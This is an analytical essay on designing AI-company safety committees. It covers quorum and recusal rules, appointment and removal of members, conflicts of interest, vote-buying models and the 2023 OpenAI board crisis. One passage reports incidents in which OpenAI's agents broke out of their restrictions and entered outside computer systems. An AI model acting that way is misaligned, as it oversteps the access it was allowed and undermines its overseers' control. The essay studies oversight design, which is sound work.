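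Someone must also decide whether a conflict exists. Members who decide for themselves can use recusal to avoid a difficult vote, and the MSPB's members gave no detailed reasons for their recusals. But if a majority can force a colleague to recuse, it can exclude a dissenter just before the vote. A company could give the decision to an outside lawyer and require a written reason, which the committee would keep with its minutes.

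### Urgent decisions and written consent

A meeting called at a day's notice will draw fewer people than one scheduled months ahead. If availability falls to 60%, a five-member committee reaches a quorum of three 68.3% of the time and a quorum of four only 33.7% of the time. With two alternates, it reaches a quorum of three 90.4% of the time. Under Delaware law, directors who join by telephone or video count as present unless the company's rules forbid it.

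Directors can also act without meeting, but only if every member consents in writing. A dissenter can force a meeting by refusing to sign, but if everyone signs, the members may never discuss the decision. In Goeree and Yariv's experiments, discussion improved groups' decisions under every voting rule. Delaware also lets a director sign up to 60 days in advance, with the consent taking effect when a specified event happens, so a member could approve a model before testing is finished. It is probably safest to forbid written consent for releases and allow it only for routine business.

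Halting a model should not require a quorum, because harm may occur while the committee waits for one. One or two members should be able to order a short pause that lapses unless the full committee confirms it within a few days. Research ethics boards have a similar shortcut for approvals. A single experienced reviewer can approve low-risk research, but only the full board can reject a study.

A Delaware board committee can't write "two votes out of five halt a launch" into its charter, because the company's rules can require more votes than a majority of those present, but not fewer. Instead, the committee can delegate the power to pause a launch to a subcommittee of one or two members, or the company can require four votes to approve a launch, which lets any two members block it. However, unless the charter prohibits it, the committee could also delegate the power to approve releases to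 one person.

### Staying away on purpose

A quorum can let a minority block a motion by staying away. Suppose a five-member committee works under a stop rule, so a launch proceeds unless the committee votes to halt it. Halting requires a quorum of four and a majority of those present. Three members want to halt and two don't. If all five attend, the motion passes 3–2. If the two stay away, there is no quorum and the launch proceeds.

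Legislators use this tactic openly. In August 2025 more than 50 Democratic members of the Texas House of Representatives left the state to prevent a vote on a new electoral map. The House has 150 seats and needs 100 members present, so their absence stopped its business for about two weeks, until enough of them returned. The House then passed the map. After a similar delay, an AI committee might not get to vote before a launch, because two weeks can be enough time for the launch to happen.

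The higher the quorum, the fewer absences it takes to block a meeting. The Delaware courts have described a company whose founder had to consent to certain actions if a committee of all eight independent directors judged them to be in the company's interest. The committee could make that judgment only if all eight attended and agreed, so any one director could leave the founder free to refuse. If each director were independently available for 85% of meetings, all eight could attend only 27% of them, even if none wanted to obstruct.

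The simplest remedy is to require a fixed number of yes votes and set the quorum no higher than that number. If halting a model takes three votes regardless of attendance, the two members in the first example gain nothing by staying home, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Every member still needs notice of each meeting and the evidence, or three allies could meet without telling the others. A committee can discourage long absences by replacing anyone who misses three meetings in a row.

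An empty seat has the same effect as a member who never attends, but the person responsible is whoever should have filled it. The FEC lost its quorum in spring 2025, and Trump named candidates for two of its seats only the following February. Companies have shorter procedures but can also be slow. One of Anthropic's board seats stayed empty from May until at least October 2026. A charter can set a deadline of, say, 60 days, after which an alternate takes the seat until the appointing body acts. The committee can then keep its quorum during the delay, although the company may have chosen the alternate too.

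## Choose who appoints, pays and removes the members

A company that fills every seat, meets its quorum and sets a strict threshold can still get the decision it wants by choosing who sits on the committee. Members may owe their seats to the chief executive, earn money from the company, hope for a job there, or fear dismissal. Researchers have measured some of these effects on company boards and drug panels.

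### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen asked whether directors monitor a chief executive less closely if they joined the board after that person took office. They call such directors *co-opted*, whoever formally appointed them. If six of a board's ten directors are co-opted, the board's co-option is 60%.

At large US companies, boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to replace the chief executive for poor performance. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to results, and their companies invested more.

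Independent directors, in the usual sense, don't work for the company or do significant business with it, but those who joined after the chief executive behaved as if they weren't independent. Coles and colleagues found that the share of the board made up of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted close monitoring better than the share of all independent directors did.

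Chief executives who do well seldom deserve dismissal, and because they stay longer, they also accumulate more co-opted directors. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but not remove it, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The measure also can't rank companies whose founders still run them. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including those the trust elected. At such a company, it's more useful to ask who proposed each member, who could have blocked the appointment, and who decides whether the member stays.

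### Ties to one company and ties to several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies, and the agency records their financial interests. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the interests of 1,379 members with 15,739 votes they cast between 1997 and 2011.

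Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. For members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors showed no statistically significant bias, with odds 1.16 times as high. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, these ratios would correspond to chances of 60%, 83% and 54%.

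Ties to several companies may cancel out, or companies may compete for experts whose reputations make them hard to influence. The result doesn't rule out a small bias among members with several ties. For members with a single tie, causation may run the other way, since a company is more likely to recruit an expert who already likes its drug.

In an earlier study, Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined FDA drug panels that met between 2001 and 2004 and found only a weak link between some kinds of conflict of interest and voting. Excluding every member with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any meeting they studied. The two studies are compatible, because a few biased votes rarely change the result on a panel of a dozen or more people. The same bias would change the result more often on an AI committee of five.

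Payments that come after the vote are harder to detect. In 2018, Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had voted on FDA panels. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of the drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors. This doesn't show that anyone traded a vote for money, but the rules at the time mainly covered interests members held before the meeting.

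The drug studies suggest that the most worrying members of an AI committee would be those whose only industry tie is to the company they oversee. The FDA had already excluded some people with serious conflicts, so its data may understate the effect of unscreened ties.

### Seventeen dismissals in one day

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. The health department also said that without the dismissals, the Trump administration couldn't have appointed a majority of members until 2028.

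Members served overlapping four-year terms, which normally prevent a new government from replacing a whole committee at once. But the terms did not protect members, because the secretary, Kennedy, could dismiss them at any time. He announced eight replacements two days after the dismissals.

The new members soon changed the committee's advice:

- In June 2025 they voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
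- In September they stopped recommending the covid vaccine to everyone and left the choice to individuals. A motion to advise requiring a prescription for it failed on a 6–6 vote.
- In December they voted 8–3 to end the recommendation that all newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative.

The evidence doesn't support conflicts of interest as a reason for removing everyone. Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of the vaccine committee's members with a reported conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy's defenders can still argue that an elected government should be able to choose its own advisers. That argument doesn't apply to an AI company, whose managers aren't elected.

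A group of medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new committee had taken. He concluded that Kennedy had probably broken the law requiring federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of members. The ruling was preliminary, and the health department said it expected a higher court to reverse it.

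The court acted nine months after the dismissals, when the new committee had already made most of its changes. An AI company could release several models in nine months. No similar law requires an AI company's advisory panel to be balanced, so its members would probably have only their contracts and the panel's charter to rely on.

### Anthropic's trust chooses its own members

Anthropic's management does not appoint the members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They hold no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors.

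Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its board had picked all five of the first trustees after a year-long search. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in the selection could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people.

Only one of the original five trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026, so the founders' first choices now have an indirect influence, through trustees choosing their successors. Self-selection protects a group from outside pressure, but it can also make the members more alike, and nobody outside the trust can easily correct a poor choice.

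The ban on financial stakes doesn't cover the prospect of a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. Kahn reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his judgment, but a trustee who may soon want one has a reason to avoid offending the company. Barring trustees from working there for two years after they leave would remove that reason.

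The one-year term also makes trustees depend on one another to keep their seats. A trustee who presses an unpopular objection can lose the seat at the next renewal, and no one has to give a reason. The trust may never have used renewal this way, but a longer term would make that harder.

The trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That criticism is fair if trustees have to judge models. It matters less if their main job is to choose capable directors and replace those who neglect safety, though they still need someone who can tell them whether a director is neglecting it.

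### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust says that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained control of more board seats. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the trust defend the stockholders' power to do this as a safeguard for them in what the lawyers call a modest experiment.

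Critics saw the same provisions as a fatal weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published before the company's prospectus, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The certificate of incorporation didn't settle the matter. In it, loops found that the trust's special share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

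Since the public offering, the power to overrule the trust, which once belonged mainly to investors, has depended on the founders and staff. The founders' special share gives them a narrow majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that they can overrule the trust only if the employees join them. The exact majorities matter and are worth checking in the prospectus sections "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock".

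A narrower check applies to one of the trust's four board seats, the "designated" seat. When the trust appoints a director to it, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

This check affects control of the board. The trust can fill three seats without anyone else's approval and the founders' votes decide another three, so the designated seat determines which side has a majority. If the nominating committee objects and the employees agree, the trust can't install its preferred fourth director.

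The nominating committee isn't independent of management either. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent one, because the trust controls the board. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's control of the board is therefore the legal reason a senior manager can help decide whether to contest the trust's choice.

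Employees could be a useful check because many understand the models and some would notice a director who ignored safety. But their jobs, and often the value of their shares, depend on the company's growth. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed the chief executive during its board crisis in 2023, which suggests that an employee vote is more likely to protect popular managers than to restrain them.

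Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that somebody should be able to remove a company's guardians. He and Idan Reiter studied Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes what happened next. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever shares by state pension funds followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

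Fried concludes that guardians who know investors can remove them will push for their mission but "can't go too far". He considers Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's for this reason, though still untested. His argument is stronger for political disputes at an ice cream company than for decisions about dangerous models, because a safety committee matters most in the rare case where its decision would lose investors a lot of money, which is also when they would most want to remove it. Protecting members from removal is also not enough if the company can get its way by another route. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed even though Unilever couldn't easily dismiss them.

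The founders still have a financial reason to favour growth. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reports for 20 November, each founder's remaining fifth would be worth about $4.3 billion. The founders may well put safety first, but an override that depends on them cannot replace one held by people without a financial stake.

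Their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain influence over time. For now, the trust's power to choose directors seems strong, but the founders and employees can limit it by acting together.

### OpenAI's committee and the company's board

OpenAI draws the members of its Safety and Security Committee from the board of its non-profit foundation, which appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. The foundation therefore has more formal power over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's. But Gioino reports that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the same person may vote for an ambitious revenue plan and later have to vote on halting the model it depends on.

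The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't share the commercial directors' duties. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He confirmed in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he would also serve on the safety committee. If the four members named in November 2025 have all stayed, the committee now has five. The three besides Kolter and Christiano probably sit on both boards, and would be a majority if they agreed.

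Christiano has an unusual history for a company overseer. He used to work at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He subjectively estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

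His public criticism makes quiet capture less likely, because anyone can compare his later votes and statements with it. He joined OpenAI's board after a series of incidents in which the company's agents broke out of their restrictions and entered outside computer systems, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). So OpenAI could have wanted his expertise, his reputation or both.

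Christiano's statement doesn't mention recusal, so it is unclear whether he would withdraw from any OpenAI decisions. If he withdrew from committee votes involving organisations he had founded or advised, the committee would lose one of its best-informed members on those votes. If he instead withdrew from outside work concerning OpenAI, the outside body would lose his help on that work and the committee would be unaffected.

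Fried thinks the foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and says Altman selected the current board. He expects no drastic action from them soon but thinks a company should design its governance for successors who may be less friendly. He also suspects OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

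Ellen Aprill, the non-profit law expert, is more positive about the agreement. She told Stokel-Walker that it protects the non-profit's role better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But she said outsiders can hardly judge how well the company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company, so even a director with no personal shares serves an organisation whose charitable budget grows when the company does. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, but they have less expertise in AI than OpenAI's committee and, unlike the committee, can't halt a model.

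### Experts who have ties to the industry

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave a committee without the people who best understand the models. Whether including such an expert improves the committee depends on how much the conflict biases that person's votes.

Suppose a generalist without ties to the company votes to release 70% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and an expert without ties votes to release 85% of safe models and 15% of unsafe ones. The table shows how the expert's voting changes if a tie multiplies the odds of a yes vote by the ratios from the FDA study. The last two columns show how much one vote should change a colleague's belief that the model is safe.

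| Member | Yes on safe models | Yes on unsafe models | A yes multiplies the odds of safety by | A no divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, no ties | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Expert, no ties | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Expert, interest only in the company (odds × 1.49) | 89% | 21% | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Expert, on an advisory board for the company alone (odds × 4.97) | 97% | 47% | 2.1 | 16 |

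An expert with an ordinary tie still judges both kinds of model better than the generalist does. An expert with the strongest tie approves almost half of unsafe models, so their yes is weaker evidence than a generalist's. But their no is the strongest evidence in the table, because the tie biases them toward yes. The accuracy figures are invented, and ties may affect votes on AI models more or less than votes on drugs.

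A company can get most of the benefit of experts who have ties to it by asking them to brief the committee and answer questions without voting. The committee loses little this way when its independent members know enough to challenge the experts. If no voting member can follow the evidence, an expert's advice may decide the vote anyway.

The United Nations had the same problem with its 40-member scientific panel on AI, which advises governments. The panel's rules allow at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation. Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts after his investigation.

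A tie to a donor is weaker than a payment from the company, and it doesn't show that the panel's findings were wrong. Some of the philanthropists who paid for early research on AI risks also backed AI companies, so banning every such link would exclude many of the researchers who know the subject best. But a limit on shared affiliations can't catch these links, because two researchers at different universities may depend on the same donor. The UN would have been in a stronger position if it had published the panel members' funding before a journalist did.

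### Terms, removal, pay and limits on ties

No one should be able to fill a majority of the seats alone, least of all the chief executive. On a five-seat committee, the independent directors might choose two members, an outside body such as a national academy of science might choose two more, and those four might choose the fifth together. Outside appointers have less to gain from a launch but may choose less carefully, so the charter should require them to publish their reasons for each choice.

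**Term length.** Short renewable terms make members depend on whoever renews them, while long terms keep poor members in place and let members' knowledge go out of date. A non-renewable term of four or five years is a reasonable compromise. Members then have no reason to please the appointer to win a second term, although they may still hope for a job elsewhere in the company.

**Staggered terms.** If terms end in different years, a new appointer has to wait before replacing a majority. The table shows the wait for a five-seat committee when members serve out their terms and nobody can dismiss them.

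| Terms | Seats that open each year | Annual rounds needed to replace three members |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 1 |
| Three years, staggered | 2, 2, then 1 | 2 |
| Five years, staggered | 1 | 3 |

Staggered terms slow the replacement of members, though resignations shorten the wait. Anthropic has adopted staggered three-year terms for its board, but they take effect only after the founders' special share disappears. Staggered terms make directors slower to respond to shareholders. Investors often dislike this, but it is an advantage for a safety committee.

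**Removal.** The vaccine committee's terms gave members little protection because the secretary could dismiss them at will. A charter should allow removal only for listed causes, such as an undisclosed conflict, repeated absence or a serious breach of confidentiality. Someone outside management should decide whether to remove a member, and the committee should publish the reason. The rule must cover the committee seat as well as any board seat. Otherwise, a board could take a troublesome director off the committee while keeping them on the board.

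Protection against removal works only if it is enforced. The law lets a president remove members of the National Labor Relations Board only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox without alleging either, and the Supreme Court let her removal stand while the case continued. A company could give dismissed committee members the right to appeal to an outside arbitrator and keep their seats until the arbitrator rules.

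Members should receive a fixed fee, set before their term begins, with no shares, options or bonuses. A fee that is too low would attract only people who are wealthy or have little time to give, while one that is too high would make members afraid to lose their seats. The company could set the fee near what members would earn for the same hours elsewhere. If it removes a member without cause, it could still pay them the fee for the rest of their term.

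The drug studies support a stricter rule for people whose only ties are to the company they oversee. These people shouldn't vote, while people with smaller ties to several AI companies could hold one seat in five. The limits should also cover the two years before and after service, and ties to the company's suppliers and investors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, so a member with a large holding in Amazon or Google has an indirect stake in Anthropic's releases.

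## Count how many captured members can change the result

Limits on money and appointments make capture less likely, but no company can rule it out. The voting rule should therefore still work when one or two members vote for management regardless of the evidence. Two numbers measure how well a rule does this.

The *forcing number* is the fewest captured votes that can pass a motion every honest member opposes. If a motion needs *k* votes, the forcing number is *k*. The *blocking number* is the fewest captured votes that can defeat a motion every honest member supports. On a committee of *n* members it is *n* − *k* + 1, because that leaves only *k* − 1 members to vote in favour.

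| Members | Majority | One vote above a majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Force 2, block 2 | Force 3, block 1 | Force 3, block 1 |
| 5 | Force 3, block 3 | Force 4, block 2 | Force 5, block 1 |
| 7 | Force 4, block 4 | Force 5, block 3 | Force 7, block 1 |
| 9 | Force 5, block 5 | Force 6, block 4 | Force 9, block 1 |

In a committee of *n* members, the number of votes needed to force a decision and the number needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1, so a rule that makes forcing harder makes blocking easier by the same amount. Which number matters depends on what the committee votes on. Suppose a motion needs four votes out of five and management wants to launch. Management needs four captured members if the motion is to approve the release, but only two if the motion is to halt it. If a halt must be unanimous, one captured member is enough.

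A company that fears wrongful releases should set a high threshold for approving a model and a low one for halting it. If OpenAI's safety committee needs a majority to halt a model, two captured members could block a halt on a committee of four, but it would take three on a committee of five.

These counts assume a fixed number of votes. If a majority of those present is enough, two captured members of a five-seat committee can win any vote that only three members attend.

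### One captured vote often decides

Honest members often disagree, so one captured member can decide the result in many cases. Under simple majority, a member decides the result when the others split evenly. In a committee of three, if the other two are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, they split in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. The next table adds the effect of one captured member who votes to release every model.

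| Members | Chance that one vote is pivotal | Unsafe models released, no one captured | Unsafe models released, one captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 21.6% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 26% | 16.3% | 34.8% |
| 7 | 19% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
| 9 | 14% | 9.9% | 19.4% |

One captured member roughly doubles the rate of wrongful releases at every committee size, but larger committees still release fewer unsafe models because they start from a lower rate. Captured votes matter less when the evidence is clear, because four other members who are each right 90% of the time split evenly in only 5% of cases.

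Requiring one vote more than a majority protects well against two captured members. On a committee of five with four votes needed, the two captured members need two of the three honest members to vote with them. The committee then decides exactly as an honest committee of three would by majority, releasing 21.6% of unsafe models. If only three votes were needed, one mistaken honest member would be enough, and the committee would release 65.7% of them. Under the same rule of a majority plus one, committees of seven and nine with two captured members also perform like honest majority-vote committees two seats smaller.

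When nobody is captured, requiring the extra vote leads to more wrongful blocks. At this level of accuracy, a committee of five that needs four votes blocks almost half of safe models, so the extra vote is most useful to a company with good reason to doubt the members' independence.

### What it costs to buy a committee

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that bribing a group can cost almost nothing, even though we might expect it to cost more than bribing one person. In his example, a developer wants to buy a green space that three neighbours own together, and two of them must agree. The sale would leave each neighbour $10,000 worse off. The developer promises each one a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

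If the other two neighbours vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote changes nothing, so she may as well take the penny. If they split, her yes vote causes the sale, but the developer makes up her loss. Each neighbour is therefore better off voting yes however the others vote. All three vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive, and the developer pays three cents for a sale that costs the neighbours $30,000.

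The neighbours gain nothing by talking it over unless they can make a binding agreement, because each still does better by voting yes. The offer works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. When every member must agree, every yes is decisive, so the developer has to pay all three in full.

The trick works only if the buyer can see how each member voted and members believe the buyer's promises. It also assumes that members don't mind casting a bad vote if it doesn't change the result. An executive would be unlikely to put such an offer in writing, but a hint that the company looks after people who take the blame for a difficult decision would work similarly.

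A buyer who can't pay members extra for casting the decisive vote can still save money by bribing more members than necessary. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) consider a three-member committee in which each member privately knows how much they would lose if a motion passed. Suppose each loss is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000. To be certain of winning, a buyer who bribes two members must offer each of them $10,000, or $20,000 in total, while bribing all three costs only about $8,900 in total.

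The third bribe lowers the price because it makes each member less likely to be decisive. A member with a loss of *v* (as a fraction of $10,000) accepts if the bribe is larger than *v* times the chance of being decisive. If the other two accept whenever their own loss is below *v*, that chance is 2*v*(1 − *v*). Multiplying it by *v* gives 2*v*²(1 − *v*), which is never more than 8/27, so there is no stable situation in which members hold out against a bribe just above $2,963.

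Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan for capturing a larger committee is to bribe at least about one and a half times as many members as the motion needs to pass, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. They also find that this number rises, up to the whole committee, when members' possible losses vary more widely. They apply the result to chief executives, who can win directors over with small favours if directors expect the motion to pass anyway.

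A buyer who faces a rival has another reason to bribe more than a bare majority. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a rival who gets a last chance to win members back. Suppose the buyer needs three votes out of five, the members don't care about the outcome, and the rival will spend up to $6,000. If the buyer bribes three members, the rival needs to win back only one, so each bribe must be $6,000, for a total of $18,000. If the buyer bribes all five, the rival must win back three, so each bribe need only be $2,000, for a total of $10,000.

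- If the first buyer pays three members, the rival has to win back only one, so each must receive $6,000. The total is $18,000.
- If the buyer pays four, the rival has to win back two, so $3,000 each is enough. The total is $12,000.
- If the buyer pays all five, the rival has to win back three, so $2,000 each is enough. The total is $10,000.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest to buy. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) replied that his results still support their broader claim that bare majorities should be rare.

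These results are theoretical, and there is no evidence that an AI company has bought votes this way. But they suggest that an investigator who looks only for one badly compromised member could miss a committee where every member has received something small.

### What a secret ballot changes

A secret ballot prevents the developer from rewarding decisive votes, because nobody outside the committee can tell who cast them. The developer can then only offer payments that depend on whether the sale goes through, which Dal Bó calculates would cost $20,000 instead of three cents.

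Secrecy also protects members from blame. If a neighbour who votes yes openly loses the respect of friends, whether or not the vote mattered, the developer has to pay for that loss too, so open voting becomes more expensive to corrupt. In the three-member case, Dal Bó's formulas imply that secrecy still raises the buyer's costs unless the personal loss is at least twice the loss from the sale itself. He recommends secrecy unless members face strong pressure from people who understand what a good vote is. Open voting also lets those people replace the members who voted badly.

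An AI safety committee's proceedings are usually confidential, so the public can't hold members to account, but managers who attend the meetings may learn how everyone voted. A company could reverse this by keeping individual votes from management and having an outside lawyer store them for later publication. Votes are hard to keep secret in a small group, though, because a unanimous result such as 5–0 reveals how each member voted.

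### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-documented contest over votes at an AI company took place on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later sued Sam Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning their charitable mission, and the 2026 trial made public much of what the directors had done.

The board shrank from nine directors to six in 2023, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced in March that he was leaving because he had also co-founded a rival AI company. Shivon Zilis left after Musk started another rival, xAI. Will Hurd, a former congressman who briefly ran for president, also left. Three of the remaining six were founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Helen Toner, a policy researcher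 at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

The directors had argued for more than a year about who should fill the empty seats, according to press reports that Willison summarised. With six directors and four votes needed, three could block an appointment, so either group could stop the other's candidates. TBPN Digest (2025), a secondhand account, attributes part of the stalemate to a disagreement over which AI safety expert to appoint. As with the deadlocks over policy, each side had a reason to wait, because new directors would affect every later vote.

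In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI. Altman objected and spoke to other directors separately. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), people familiar with the conversations said that he misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that others agreed Toner should resign. If she had left, the board's three founders would have been a majority of the five remaining directors. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’ OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says of Elon Musk* reports that Brockman testified that he supported removing her, and also removing D'Angelo or partly recusing him because Quora had launched a competing chatbot.

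But the founders weren't a bloc. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, Reuters reported. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. He got one when departures cut the board from nine members to six. That lowered the number of votes he needed from five to four, and he and the independent directors had four.

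At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions, and sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check it with the other people it described. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

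On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, according to Deccan Herald. Brockman left too. Toner testified that a pattern that included Altman's dishonesty and his resistance to board oversight, rather than a single cause, led to the removal, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley testified that the board's structure depended on leaders who kept it informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification, Quartz (2026) reported.

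All four votes were necessary. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* suggests that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the firing if he had stayed. Four is also a majority of seven, so his vote alone would not have stopped it, and he would have had to change the mind of one of the four.

Pressure on the board began within a day. On the Saturday, Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company to investors, while OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety practices, according to reports collected by Fortune (2023). McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company could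 be consistent with the mission. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

Staff threatened to leave en masse, Fortune (2024) reported, and Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, made contingency plans. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He testified that he had deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first did not know about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans, CTech reported. On Monday he posted that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, according to Newsday, and he signed a letter calling for Altman's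 return. He has since said he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, and he testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

Sutskever's vote was no longer pivotal when he reversed his position, though his reversal is often treated as the turning point. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of three. They could probably have kept Altman out under the board's voting rule, yet within five days they agreed to bring him back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. Staff and investors had no votes, but staff could leave and investors could withdraw their support, and the directors couldn't run OpenAI without them.

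The crisis is weaker evidence about a decision to halt a model. Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Employees may tolerate a delayed launch more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive, and the board might have kept more of their support if it had explained itself better. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got clarity about Altman's alleged lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Still, a committee that expects to halt an important launch should know in advance who will carry out the order if senior managers refuse.

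### Why networks need more members than meetings

Engineers face a similar problem when some computers in a network may fail or send false messages. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a network needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may send different messages to different members. Four computers can therefore withstand one such member, and seven can withstand two.

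The number is easiest to derive for a network in which messages can arrive late. A computer has to act on *n* − *f* answers, because the *f* traitors may never reply. But the *f* missing answers may be from honest computers with slow connections, in which case all *f* traitors are among those that replied. Then only *n* − 2*f* of the answers are honest, and they must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

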